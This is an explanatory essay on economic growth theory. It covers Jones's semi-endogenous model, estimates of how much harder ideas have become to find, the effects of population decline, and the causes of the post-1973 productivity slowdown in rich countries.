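In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) argued that the United States was far from its long-run path. Schooling and the share of workers in research had been rising for decades. As long as they rise steadily, income per person can grow at a constant rate faster than population growth alone could sustain. Jones attributed 80% of recent American growth to these two changes and less than 20% to growth in the world's population.

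His method treats income per person as the product of several quantities, including the skills of the average worker, the share of people with jobs and the stock of ideas. When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so each accounts for part of the growth in income per person. Growth in ideas is further split between population growth and the rising share of workers in research.

*The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) repeated the exercise for output per hour worked, and Jones's 2022 review repeated it for income per person. Both found that capital had grown about as fast as output, so it contributed almost nothing of its own to growth.

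| Percentage points of growth per year | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 | Jones, since the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling and skills | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Larger share of people in work | not applicable | 0.2 |
| Better allocation of talent | not separated | 0.3 |
| Larger share of workers in research | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

According to good records, the average American's schooling lengthened by almost a year per decade during the 20th century. Each extra year raises a worker's wages by roughly 5 to 7%, so the increase in schooling added about half a percentage point to annual growth in income per person. The share of Americans with jobs also rose, from about 55% in 1950 to 62%, mainly because more women took paid work.

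The allocation of talent is much harder to measure, and Jones describes his figure as rough. In 1960, discrimination kept many women and Black Americans out of jobs they would have done well. Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues estimated that the decline in discrimination added 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. Other researchers found that American manufacturing had become worse at directing workers and capital to their best uses, but most of that apparent decline may be measurement error.

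Subtracting these three contributions from 2% leaves about 1% a year for ideas. Jones assumed that 1% more researchers eventually produce one-third of a percent more technology (λ = 1 and β = 3). The labour force grew by 1% a year, so population growth accounts for 0.33 points. The share of people doing research must have grown by about 2% a year to account for the other 0.67. Together, these mean the number of researchers grew by 3% a year, so λn/β = 1 × 3% / 3 = 1%.

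This makes the theory fit the growth record but doesn't test it, because Jones calculated the growth of the research share from the growth that remained unexplained. If he had assumed one-half instead of one-third, population and the research share would each have contributed half a point. Fernald and Jones started from data showing that the number of researchers in advanced countries grew by 4.2% a year. They then chose an exponent of 0.38 to match this to growth in ideas of 1.6% a year. Official counts probably also miss a lot of research, such as starting a new kind of company.

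### Why most of these gains must end

In this theory, only population growth can raise income per person indefinitely. Time in school is limited by the length of a life, and the share of people with jobs cannot exceed 100%. Once everyone is in the work that suits them best, moving people between jobs cannot raise income further. If all the other gains ended and population still grew by 1% a year, growth in income per person would fall from 2% a year to about 0.3%.

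Schooling has already levelled off. Americans born in the 1880s spent about seven years in education and those born in the 1970s spent nearly fourteen, but later generations have not spent longer. Since the 1990s, about 85% of young Americans have finished high school and about a third have completed a four-year degree.

The research workforce has much more room to grow. According to figures Jones cites, the world has fewer than 10 million full-time researchers, or one or two for every thousand people. If the share were 1.5 per thousand and grew by 2% a year, it would take about 175 years to reach 5% of the population. Many people who could do research have never had the chance. Women made up less than 3% of American inventors in 1976 and less than 12% in 2016. China and India each have more people than the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined, but until recently they contributed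 little to frontier research.

Even a large increase in the number of researchers has a modest effect on income when ideas are hard to find. With Jones's exponent of one-third, tripling the number of researchers would eventually raise income per person by about 44%, roughly the same gain as 18 years of growth at 2% a year.

The research workforce has also begun to grow more slowly. In the United States, its growth fell from 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.1% between 2003 and 2018. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, growth fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The slowdown almost disappears when China and Russia are included, but some of China's researchers are probably working on things that other countries have already invented.

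If the slower rates last, the theory implies that growth in ideas will eventually fall by about a third. Using a model of this kind, the economist Kruse-Andersen projected in 2017 that income per person would grow by an average of only 0.45% a year up to 2100, even without slower population growth. Most economists expect growth closer to its past rate. In a survey that Davidson reports, they forecast on average that world income per person would grow by 2.1% a year to 2100, although this includes catch-up growth in poorer countries.

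### Steady growth while American population growth slowed

Roodman considers population growth a sensible candidate for the ultimate source of steady growth, but points out that it does not fit American history well. US population growth has fallen fourfold since the 1820s. With λ and β fixed, growth in income per person should have fallen fourfold too, but it held steady.

One reply is that Americans also use ideas from abroad, so the relevant measure is the number of researchers in all advanced countries. That number grew much faster than any country's population because a rising share of workers did research and more countries reached the frontier. Davidson adds that ideas take time to raise productivity, so slower population growth would affect it only after a delay, and that frontier growth seems to have slowed since about 2000. He therefore counts the American record as only weak evidence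 against the theory.

This explanation depends partly on luck, because the temporary gains had to grow at about the right time to make up for slower population growth. They did not have to match it exactly, since American growth was less steady than a long-run graph suggests. According to Fernald and Jones, income per person grew by 1.76% a year between 1870 and 1929 and by 2.23% between 1929 and 2007, though part of the increase reflects changes in how statisticians measure output.

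The accounts also begin around 1950, so they do not show what kept growth steady in the late 19th century or the first half of the 20th, when the decline in American population growth was already well under way. Roodman concludes that steady growth may be a temporary interruption of a longer acceleration, or a transition to slower growth.

### The knife-edge problem

Several other theories produce steady growth without population growth. Most of them work only if some parameter has one exact value, a requirement economists call a knife-edge condition.

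Paul Romer's 1990 model, for example, requires β to be exactly 0, so that a constant number of researchers always raises technology by the same percentage each year. Suppose this percentage is 2%. If β were 0.5 instead, growth would halve in 100 years and keep falling towards zero. If β were −0.5, each idea would make further ideas easier to find, and technology would reach infinity after 100 years.

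Davidson explains why a value of exactly 0 would be a strange coincidence. Research gets harder as easy discoveries run out, but new tools such as the internet make researchers more productive. These effects have different causes, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. He compares this to expecting an even tennis match when one player has a broken arm and the other has a broken leg.

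An approximate balance would be enough to explain a century of steady growth. With β at 0.1, growth would fall only from 2% to about 1.7% over 100 years, which would be hard to notice in the data. The more serious problem for Romer's model is that the number of researchers rose more than tenfold between 1950 and 2007. With β near 0, growth should have risen enormously as a result.

Theories that rely on machines or education depend on similarly exact conditions. Marvin Frankel's 1962 model assumes that giving each worker twice as much capital makes workers exactly twice as productive. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, remarked that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck". Robert Lucas's 1988 model relies on people becoming ever more skilled, and requires someone who knows twice as much to learn exactly twice as fast. Otherwise, longer schooling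 has only a limited effect. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive, 20 years make a researcher about 2.7 times as productive as someone with none. The next generation gains nothing further from the same 20 years.

Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of growth models needs some knife-edge condition to produce steady growth, but not all such conditions are implausible. Semi-endogenous theory needs population to grow exponentially. Jones defends this condition on biological grounds, since people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their numbers.

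Biology allows population to grow exponentially, but it doesn't keep the growth rate constant once couples choose how many children to have. The world population growth rate has fallen by more than half since 1963. Semi-endogenous theory therefore explains past steady growth much better than it supports a forecast that steady growth will continue.

In Galor and Weil's theory, growth could stay steady without any parameter having to take an exact value. Faster progress leads people to have smaller families, which later slows progress, and slower progress has the opposite effect. Davidson doubts that this will stabilise growth this century, because the United Nations expects birth rates to keep falling.

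Pietro Peretto proposed another such mechanism in *Robust Endogenous Growth* (2020). In his model, better technology makes research more productive, which by itself would make growth accelerate without limit. But as the economy grows, new firms enter and spread research across more products. Each product then improves more slowly, and overall growth settles at a constant rate.

Davidson found two implications of the model hard to believe. The model requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, but a few large companies dominate many industries. It also implies that if a government banned new products and the economy kept investing the same share of output in technology, output would become infinite at a finite date. If that were true, every new company would be doing enormous harm to future generations.

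Peretto's model may also rely on a hidden knife-edge assumption, that a firm's fixed costs rise in exact proportion to the quality of its technology. Peretto confirmed to Davidson that steady growth would disappear if costs rose with quality to the power of 0.9 instead. There may be a good reason for the assumption, since otherwise fixed costs might eventually shrink to nothing or take up all of a firm's spending. Davidson put the probability that semi-endogenous theory explains the recent period of steady growth at about 75%. He gave about 20% to some mechanism, perhaps one not yet identified, that will keep growth steady until 2100.

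### When the population shrinks

If the number of researchers leveled off, progress would slow but never stop. With β = 3, growth in ideas would fall from 1% a year to 0.25% after a century, but incomes would still eventually pass any given level.

A shrinking population changes this result. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, supposed that the number of people finding ideas falls by a constant percentage, η, every year. Technology then approaches a ceiling:

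A* = A₀ · (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

A₀ is today's technology and g is its growth rate today. There is a ceiling because total future research is finite. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, all the research they will ever do adds up to 100 years of work at today's level.

With g and η both at 1%, λ = 1 and β = 3, the expression is the cube root of 4, or about 1.59. Income per person would rise by another 59% and then stop growing. At 2% annual growth, that gain would take 23 years. The values λ = 0.75 and β = 2, which are also plausible, give a final gain of about 90%. If the population shrinks by only 0.5% a year, λ = 1 and β = 3 also give a gain of about 90%, and the first half of it takes roughly 85 years. Even in Romer's model, with β = 0, growth eventually stops, though incomes first rise by 170%.

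Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, after a 2019 book on population decline by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson. In his model, an average of 2.2 children per family leads to unlimited growth and an average of 1.9 leads to stagnation, though families would hardly notice the difference. He also found that if a society waited too long before trying to raise birth rates, even the best policy from then on could leave it with a shrinking population.

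In some models, income per person keeps growing as the population shrinks because each person has more machines, but these models assume that machines never wear out. Capital actually loses perhaps 3 to 5% of its value each year, much faster than populations are likely to shrink, so the stock of machines would decline along with the number of people. Jones accepts that groups with large families could come to make up more of the population, as ultra-Orthodox Jews have in Israel, and eventually reverse the population decline.

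His result also assumes that the share of people finding ideas stays the same. A rising share could keep the number of researchers growing for decades after the population peaks.

According to Vogl's formula for long-run population growth, population would shrink by 1% a year if women had about 1.5 children each. The average in high-income countries was about 1.7 when Jones wrote, which implies a long-run decline of about 0.7% a year. IISD's *Global population to peak this century* reports that one person in four lives in a country whose population has peaked.

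The United Nations projects that world population will peak in the mid-2080s and then fall by less than 0.1% a year, to 10.2 billion in 2100. Under that projection, the theory would predict slowing growth for most of this century rather than an approach to Jones's ceiling. But Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the peak in 2056, which would start the decline about 30 years sooner. Red Star News (红星新闻) reports that they found birth rates trending down in 219 countries and territories, with no clear sign of lasting stability in any of them.

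China matters especially because it has supplied much of the recent growth in researchers. The UN projects that its population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). That is a decline of about 1% a year, so the number of Chinese researchers can keep growing only if the share of people doing research rises faster than the population falls.

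## Whether harder ideas, and not fewer births, ended the acceleration

The main rival to Davidson's explanation is that ideas became so much harder to find in the 20th century that growth would have stopped accelerating even if parents had kept having large families. Birth rates in rich countries began to fall around 1880, but research effort kept growing. In the United States it was about 23 times as large in the 2000s as in the 1930s, yet technology was improving more slowly, which a shortage of researchers cannot explain.

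The best-known evidence comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Research effort rose substantially in every industry, product and group of firms they studied, and it nearly always became less productive.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers once raised wheat yields by 2% a year and the same growth now takes 200, research productivity has halved.

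"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in technology across the whole American economy by growth in total factor productivity (TFP), averaged over each decade. Its measure of research effort starts with all spending on "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Dividing this total by the average pay of male graduates gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.

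US research effort grew by 4.3% a year between the 1930s and the 2000s, while growth in total factor productivity (TFP) fell by a little less than half. Research productivity, or TFP growth per unit of research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 41, or just over 5% a year. At that pace, the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep TFP growing at the same rate.

Research productivity could appear to fall across a whole economy only because the number of products has grown. If twice as many researchers work on twice as many products, each product may improve as fast as before, and research on it may be as productive as ever. Peretto's model, in which new firms spread research more thinly, relies on this idea. Bloom and colleagues therefore also studied single products.

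The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern known as Moore's law. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) reports that American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research effort rose almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, according to Chicago Booth's *Economy-Boosting Ideas Are Increasingly Hard to Find*.

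Medicine shows a similar decline in research productivity, with a partial recovery. The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year showed little trend for decades, although drug companies' research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Research productivity had fallen to one-eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, but approvals then increased, which brought it back to about a fifth of that level. Counting drugs gives minor treatments the same weight as major ones, so Bloom and colleagues also compared research on cancer and heart disease with the fall in deaths. For cancer, productivity fell by 5.7% a year when they measured research by the number of clinical trials, but by only 0.6% when they counted all scientific publications on the disease.

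### From research productivity to β

The difficulty of ideas, β, is the percentage by which research productivity falls each time technology improves by 1%. It is measured per 1% because some technologies have advanced much further than others, so a fall in research productivity does not by itself show how quickly ideas are getting harder to find.

Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, but the number of transistors per chip grew by about 35% a year, so β is only 0.2 (6.8 divided by 35). Each improvement made the next only slightly harder, but chips improved so much that research productivity still fell quickly. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by just over 5% a year while TFP grew by only about 1.5%, so β is above 3. The 2017 estimates were as follows.

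| Field | Period | Change in research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −9.9% or −6.2% | 7.2 or 4.5 |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | −7.3% or −4.4% | 6.3 or 3.8 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −6.1% or −3.3% | 6.8 or 3.7 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% or +1.3% | 2.5 or −0.9 |
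| New medicines | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | not comparable |

The crops have two estimates each because Bloom and colleagues used a narrower and a broader measure of research. Cotton is the only exception to the decline, and only on one measure. New medicines have no β because their output is measured as a number of drugs rather than a growth rate.

Davidson uses the published estimate for the whole economy, which corresponds to a β of 3.1. He also cites Besiroglu's work on machine-learning software, which implies a β of 0.15, and other papers that find a β below 1.

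Technology in these estimates means TFP, as does A in the condition for acceleration, λ/ρ > β, so the β of 3.1 needs no conversion. Some models instead measure technology by how much it multiplies each person's work. If labour receives 70% of income, TFP growth of 0.7% is equivalent to 1% growth in that measure, so a β of 3.1 becomes about 2.2. The left side of the condition shrinks by the same proportion, so the choice of measure does not affect whether growth accelerates.

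Estimates of β also depend on research crowding, λ. The table assumes that λ is 1. If it is 0.75, duplicated work accounts for part of the fall in productivity. Research productivity for the whole economy then falls by 4.1% a year instead of 5.3%, which lowers β from 3.4 to about 2.6. But the condition for acceleration depends only on the fixed share, ρ, and the ratio of λ to β, which hardly changes.

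### How firm the estimate is

More young people now go to college, so the average graduate may be less talented than in the 1930s. If so, graduates' average pay has risen more slowly than pay for a given level of talent, and dividing research spending by average pay exaggerates the growth in research effort. Bloom and colleagues roughly corrected for this by adding 1% a year to the growth in graduates' pay, which lowered β to 2.5. When they divided research spending by GDP per person instead, β was 2.6.

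Inventors who worked alone or on a factory floor rarely appear in research statistics. If they were more common in the 1930s than they are now, research effort has grown by less than 23-fold. But with TFP growth of 1.5% a year, the conclusion would change only if research effort had grown less than threefold since the 1930s. β would then be below 1.4, the value above which fewer births are enough to stop the acceleration.

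The main estimate leaves out research done in other countries, even though the United States also uses foreign ideas. The number of researchers in the OECD rose 3.4-fold after 1981, so the fall in research productivity is at least as large when they are counted.

A harder objection is that research productivity may have fallen for reasons other than ideas becoming harder to find. Bloom and colleagues observed that research increased and growth did not, and they mention two other possible explanations. Established companies may do more research simply to protect their market position, or a decline in publicly funded basic research may have left companies with less to build on.

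Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used 45 years of records on the patents of all American firms to examine separately how much research it took to produce a patent and how much firms grew when they patented more. The average number of patents per unit of research had risen. Firms whose patenting grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship had stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after allowing for patents had declined.

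If they are right, something other than invention has been holding firms back, and in Bloom and colleagues' method, its effects look like ideas getting harder to find. The true β would then be lower than 3.1. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. The dispute also matters for AI because adding researchers helps much less if the bottleneck is elsewhere, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out.

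Patents are an imperfect count of ideas. Firms may now patent smaller advances, which would make research look more productive than it is. The steady relationship between patents and growth is evidence against this, as is the finding in the 2025 version of *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* of little general decline in firms' high-quality patenting. Firms also do not patent every improvement. A better way to run a warehouse, for example, can raise productivity without being patented. The unexplained decline in growth could mean that such improvements have become harder to find.

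Fort and colleagues' evidence therefore weakens the case for a β as high as 3 in recent decades. It has little bearing on the end of the acceleration, because the growth rate of frontier income had levelled off by the early 20th century, long before their records begin.

### If productivity grows by constant amounts

Bloom and colleagues measure ideas by the percentage they add to productivity, so an idea that raises productivity by 1% counts the same in 1930 as in 2010. They acknowledge that this definition is convenient, and that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

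Philippon's finding that TFP rises by constant amounts suggests measuring research productivity by the amount ideas add to TFP, rather than by the percentage. At 1.5% a year, American TFP roughly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s, so a 1% improvement added about three times as much in the 2000s as in the 1930s. Measured by amount, research productivity fell about 14-fold instead of 41-fold, but a researcher in the 2000s still added far less to TFP than one in the 1930s.

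TFP can grow by constant amounts even if β is high. If a constant number of researchers added the same amount to TFP every year, β would be 1. If adding that amount takes 23 times as much research once TFP has tripled, β is nearly 4.

Bloom and colleagues' data fall between the two patterns. With constant percentage growth, TFP would have grown as fast in the 2000s as in the 1930s. If TFP had instead risen by a constant amount each year, its growth rate would have fallen by about two-thirds. In fact, the rate fell by a little under half. This is a weak test because it compares only two periods, one with the Great Depression and the other with the 2008 financial crisis.

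If productivity grows by a roughly fixed amount each year between occasional increases in that amount, as Philippon finds, then percentage growth declines between those increases even without fewer births or a higher β. The acceleration would then have ended because no comparable increase has followed the one he dates to around 1930. But his result doesn't explain why the increases happened, so it doesn't show whether a larger population would have brought another one.

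### Davidson's counterfactual

Davidson accepts that research has run into steep diminishing returns, but argues that they did not end the acceleration. If extra output had kept leading to extra people, research effort would have grown faster and faster, which could have more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Roodman likewise thinks that accelerating growth and falling returns to research conflict less than they seem to.

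This also explains why the 23-fold rise in research effort did not accelerate growth. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, research effort that grows by 4.3% a year produces steady TFP growth of about 1.4%, close to the actual average. To double TFP growth, research effort would have to grow by 8.6% a year. TFP growth therefore accelerates only if the number of researchers grows by a rising percentage each year, as population once did.

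The condition λ/ρ > β shows how much the link from output to population matters. The table uses a λ of 1. Land's share is a third in the farming economy and a tenth in the modern ones, where labour's share is 0.6.

| Economy | Inputs that output cannot enlarge | ρ | Growth accelerates if β is below | Result if β is 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, more output leads to more people | Land | 1/3 | 3 | Almost steady growth |
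| Modern, more output leads to more people | Land | 0.1 | 10 | Acceleration |
| Modern, more output does not lead to more people | Land and labour | 0.7 | 1.4 | No acceleration |

If population still responded to output in a modern economy, harder ideas alone would stop the acceleration only if β were above 10, or above 20 if land's share is 0.05. The estimate of β for the whole economy is about 3, and the highest estimate for a single crop is 7.2. With a β of 3.1, the scale exponent B for output would be 1 − 0.1 × 3.1, or 0.69, so each doubling of output would have raised the growth rate by about 61%.

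Once higher output no longer led to a larger population, growth would have stopped accelerating even if ideas had become harder to find at only half the measured rate. The lower estimates of β, 2.5 and 2.6, lead to the same result. If money could not buy research, any β above 0 would eventually have been enough to stop the acceleration.

These calculations support Davidson's conclusion about the modern economy, but the margin was smaller when births began to fall. In England in 1860, the limit was only 3.4, not far above 3.1, so a somewhat higher β could have stopped the acceleration on its own. By the middle of the 20th century, land mattered much less in rich countries, and harder ideas could have stopped the acceleration only if β had risen enormously.

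Davidson also cites growth models in which the demographic transition ends the acceleration. These are weaker independent evidence than they seem, because models such as Charles Jones's use one fixed value of β for all of history. That assumption rules out a rise in β as the cause, even if β did rise and end the acceleration.

The difficulty of ideas matters much more to the separate question of how far the acceleration could have gone. Biology would have limited population growth to about 4% a year. If the number of researchers had grown at that rate too, a β of 3.1 would have held TFP growth to about 1.3% a year. With capital's share at 0.3, labour's at 0.6 and land's at 0.1, world output would then have grown by about 5% a year, barely faster than the 4.9% it reached between 1950 and 1973. With Kremer's β of 0.6, output growth would instead have risen to about 13%.

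If β is about 3, population growth alone would therefore not have brought world economic growth anywhere near 30% a year. Fewer births kept research effort from growing ever faster, and because ideas were getting harder to find, the large increase in research that did take place produced only steady growth.

### Whether β rose or was always high

Harder ideas can explain the end of the acceleration only if β rose. A high β today does not show that it did, because β could have been 3.1 since the invention of farming. In that case, each improvement has always made the next one harder to find, and research productivity has been falling all along.

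If β was always about 3, the ideas loop was probably too weak to accelerate growth until industry made the economy less dependent on land. Growth would then have accelerated only from that change until births fell.

If growth had been accelerating since ancient times, β was probably lower then. Roodman's B of 0.55, together with a λ of 1 and a land share of a third, implies a β of about 1.35, less than half the modern estimate. That is just below 1.4, so growth could have kept accelerating very slowly after births fell. On these numbers, ending the acceleration took both fewer births and a rise in β. But if land's share was a quarter, the same B implies a β of 1.8, and fewer births alone would have been enough.

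Bloom and colleagues' data show no steady rise in β since 1930. Their figures imply that research productivity fell about fivefold between the 1930s and the 1960s, almost fivefold again by the 1980s, and then only 1.7-fold by the 2000s. Even if TFP grew by just 1% a year in that last period, β was about 2.4, below the average for the whole series. The steepest fall came between the 1960s and the 1980s, so β may have risen temporarily in those decades. But the sharp drop in productivity growth after 1973 would appear in these figures as a fall in research productivity whether or not harder ideas contributed to it.

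The data begin too late to show whether β rose around 1900, when growth in frontier income levelled off. Historians could test this by combining estimates of 19th-century TFP with counts of inventors, engineers and patents. If β was already 3.1 in the 19th century, research productivity should have fallen about 8.6-fold each time TFP doubled. A much smaller fall would mean that β rose later.

Such a test would also have to track what researchers were working on. Bloom and colleagues suggest that β may be high for education and aircraft speed, but is very low for chips. The average could rise because research moved into fields with a higher β, even if β stayed the same within each field. Comparing the same fields over time would distinguish this shift from a rise in β within fields. Davidson leaves open how much β has varied, and suggests that long periods of slow progress may alternate with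 periods when discoveries come easily.

Better population estimates for farming societies could also help. If they showed that growth clearly accelerated while land's share was at least a third, and if λ was no higher than 1, then β must have been below 3. Existing estimates are too poor to support this inference.

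## What slowed productivity in rich countries after 1973

From about 1973, output per hour of work in rich countries grew more slowly than it had since the Second World War. This is what economists usually mean by "the productivity slowdown", and it is narrower than the end of hyperbolic growth. Growth dropped from one fairly steady rate to a lower one, decades after income per person at the frontier had stopped accelerating. The slowdown matters here because world output growth fell at the same time and some of the proposed causes could also have kept growth from speeding up.

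### The size of the slowdown

Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016) divides American growth since 1947 into fast and slow periods. The first four rows of the table show his figures, which cover businesses outside farming. The last row comes from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth of US output per hour, per year |
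|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

If growth had stayed at 2.7% after 1973, an hour of American work in 1994 would have produced about 28% more than it did.

Growth fell even further in Western Europe and Japan than in the United States. In Maddison's figures, Western European income per person grew 4.1% a year between 1950 and 1973, but only 1.8% a year over the next 25 years. Over the same periods, growth fell from 8.1% to 2.3% in Japan and from 2.5% to 2.0% in the United States.

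The revival between 1995 and 2004 came mainly from computers and the internet, as chips improved quickly and companies reorganised their work around the new technology. *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic, 2023) reports statistical tests that date the changes in American growth to early 1973, the end of 1995 and early 2006. The 2006 change came before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused it.

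American productivity growth has since picked up. Output per hour rose by 2.2% in 2025, according to official figures in Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*, and by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Fernald and his colleagues found that productivity in 2022 was roughly on its slow pre-pandemic trend, so most of the improvement has probably come since then. The figures are still changing. In March 2026 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it thought.

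### The end of catch-up in Europe and Japan

After World War II, Western Europe and Japan grew quickly by catching up with the United States. In Maddison's figures, Japan's income per person rose from about 20% of the American level in 1950 to 69% in 1973. Western Europe's rose from 48% to 69%. If American income grows by 2% a year and another country doubles its income relative to America's in 23 years, that country grows by about 5% a year. Once it stops catching up, its growth falls to 2%, even if technology is improving as fast as ever.

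Fernald and colleagues therefore think a widespread slowdown from the pace of the 1950s and 1960s was to be expected. This explanation is weaker for Western Europe, which stopped gaining on the United States when its income per person was still only about two-thirds of the American level. Part of that gap exists because Europeans work fewer hours. On one measure, France's TFP was already slightly above the American level in 1985, although the ranking depends on how statisticians compare prices between countries. Europe did not close the remaining gap later. Inklaar (2020), in *Does Disappointing European Productivity Growth Reflect a Slowing Trend?*, finds that after the mid-1990s European TFP stopped converging on the American level or began to fall behind it.

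Slower catch-up by Western Europe and Japan explains more of the fall in world output growth than any other cause of the rich-country slowdown. These economies produced about a third of world output in 1973. Weighted by their shares of output, the slowdown in their income per person took about one percentage point off world growth, slightly more than half of its fall from 4.9% to 3.0%. Slower growth in American income took off only about a tenth of a point.

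But the United States had nobody to catch up with, so its own slowdown needs another explanation.

### Whether statisticians missed the growth

American productivity may have kept growing without showing up in the statistics. GDP counts products at the prices people pay, so a free map or video call adds very little to it, however useful it is. Statisticians may also count a price increase as inflation when it reflects a better product.

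Syverson tested whether mismeasurement could explain the slowdown that began around 2005. He calculated that by 2015 the United States was producing about $2.7 trillion a year less than it would have if growth had continued at its earlier pace. For mismeasurement to explain the whole gap, the average American would have had to receive $8,400 a year in new benefits that GDP does not count.

He found little sign of benefits on that scale. Productivity growth had slowed in 29 of the 30 countries he compared, and the slowdown was no greater in countries with larger digital industries or more homes with broadband. The highest estimate of what people gain from the internet beyond what they pay for it was $842 billion, even with a generous value placed on their time online. Digital industries' output, adjusted for prices, had grown by about $545 billion since 2004, but benefits on that scale would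 have required true growth six times as large.

His last test compared the economy's measured output with total income. If companies were paying workers to make products and then giving those products away, income should exceed measured output. It did, but the gap opened in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from unusually high profits rather than wages.

These tests do not cover the 1970s. For mismeasurement to explain the earlier slowdown, the errors would have had to grow suddenly around 1973 and then shrink around 1995. The slowdown was also large in industries such as pipelines and electricity, whose output is easier to count than a bank's or a school's.

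### Oil shocks and flat energy use

Higher oil prices may have contributed to the slowdown. In October 1973, Arab oil producers stopped selling to countries that supported Israel, and the price of oil soared. William Nordhaus's NBER paper *The Productivity Slowdown of the 1970s* (2005) compares American productivity growth by industry for 1959–1973 and 1973–1995. It reports that industries hit by the energy crises, including oil extraction, utilities, cars and air travel, accounted for about two-thirds of the slowdown.

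Expensive fuel could have reduced productivity growth by making existing machines uneconomic to run. Advisor Perspectives' *How the 1970s Changed the U.S. Economy* (2020) suggests that inventors could also no longer count on cheap, portable energy, which may have changed what they invented. Energy prices seem to matter in other countries too. Barry Eichengreen and two colleagues identified 77 sharp and lasting falls in TFP growth around the world, and Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* (2015) quotes their finding that energy-price shocks were among the global factors associated with these falls.

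The part of the theory about uneconomic machines has failed a direct test. If expensive fuel had made old equipment obsolete, buyers should have offered less for it second-hand. *Energy Obsolescence and the Productivity Slowdown* compares prices for used machine tools and construction equipment before and after the oil shocks and finds no general fall. Prices for used construction equipment, which consumed more energy, tended to rise after 1973. The timing also fits the theory poorly, because oil prices collapsed in 1986 but productivity growth did not recover until 1995.

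Americans had used more and more energy per person for generations, but the increase stopped in the 1970s. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who worked on nanotechnology, argues that inventions that needed a lot of power, such as flying cars, then stalled, while computing advanced because it could improve without a growing supply of energy. He blames the end of the increase on regulation and public hostility to new sources of power, above all nuclear power, more than on any physical shortage.

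Hall's theory could explain why progress since the 1970s has been uneven across technologies. But flat energy use may partly be a result of slower growth rather than its cause, since people whose incomes grow more slowly buy less fuel, and economies need less as they shift towards services. The revival after 1995 is a more serious problem for the theory, because output per hour grew by 2.8% a year for a decade while energy use per person stayed roughly flat. Rich countries can evidently return to their post-war rate of productivity growth without using more energy per person.

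### Inventions that could happen only once

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks that the fast growth before 1970 was the exception. Electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water transformed daily life, but many of the gains, such as freeing women from carrying water, could happen only once. Gordon asks audiences whether they would rather give up running water and indoor toilets or everything invented since 2002. People find the choice so obvious that they laugh, according to the Bush Center's *Gordon's Challenge to Growth Believers*. *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon 2012) concluded that long-run growth might fall to half or less of its 1860–2007 rate.

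Tyler Cowen's *The Great Stagnation* (2011) gives a similar explanation but lists more sources of earlier growth. Americans had fertile land to settle, bright children with little schooling to educate, and major inventions to apply. Cowen calls these "low-hanging fruit" and argues that most were gone by the 1970s.

The record fits the idea of one great wave. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018) estimates that output per hour in the whole American economy grew by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970, 1.8% from 1970 to 2006 and 1.0% from 2006 to 2016. The computer boom was much shorter than the earlier wave. *Transatlantic Technologies* (Gordon and Sayed, 2020) finds that productivity growth slowed after 2005 in the United States and ten European countries, which suggests that computing gave both economies a temporary lift.

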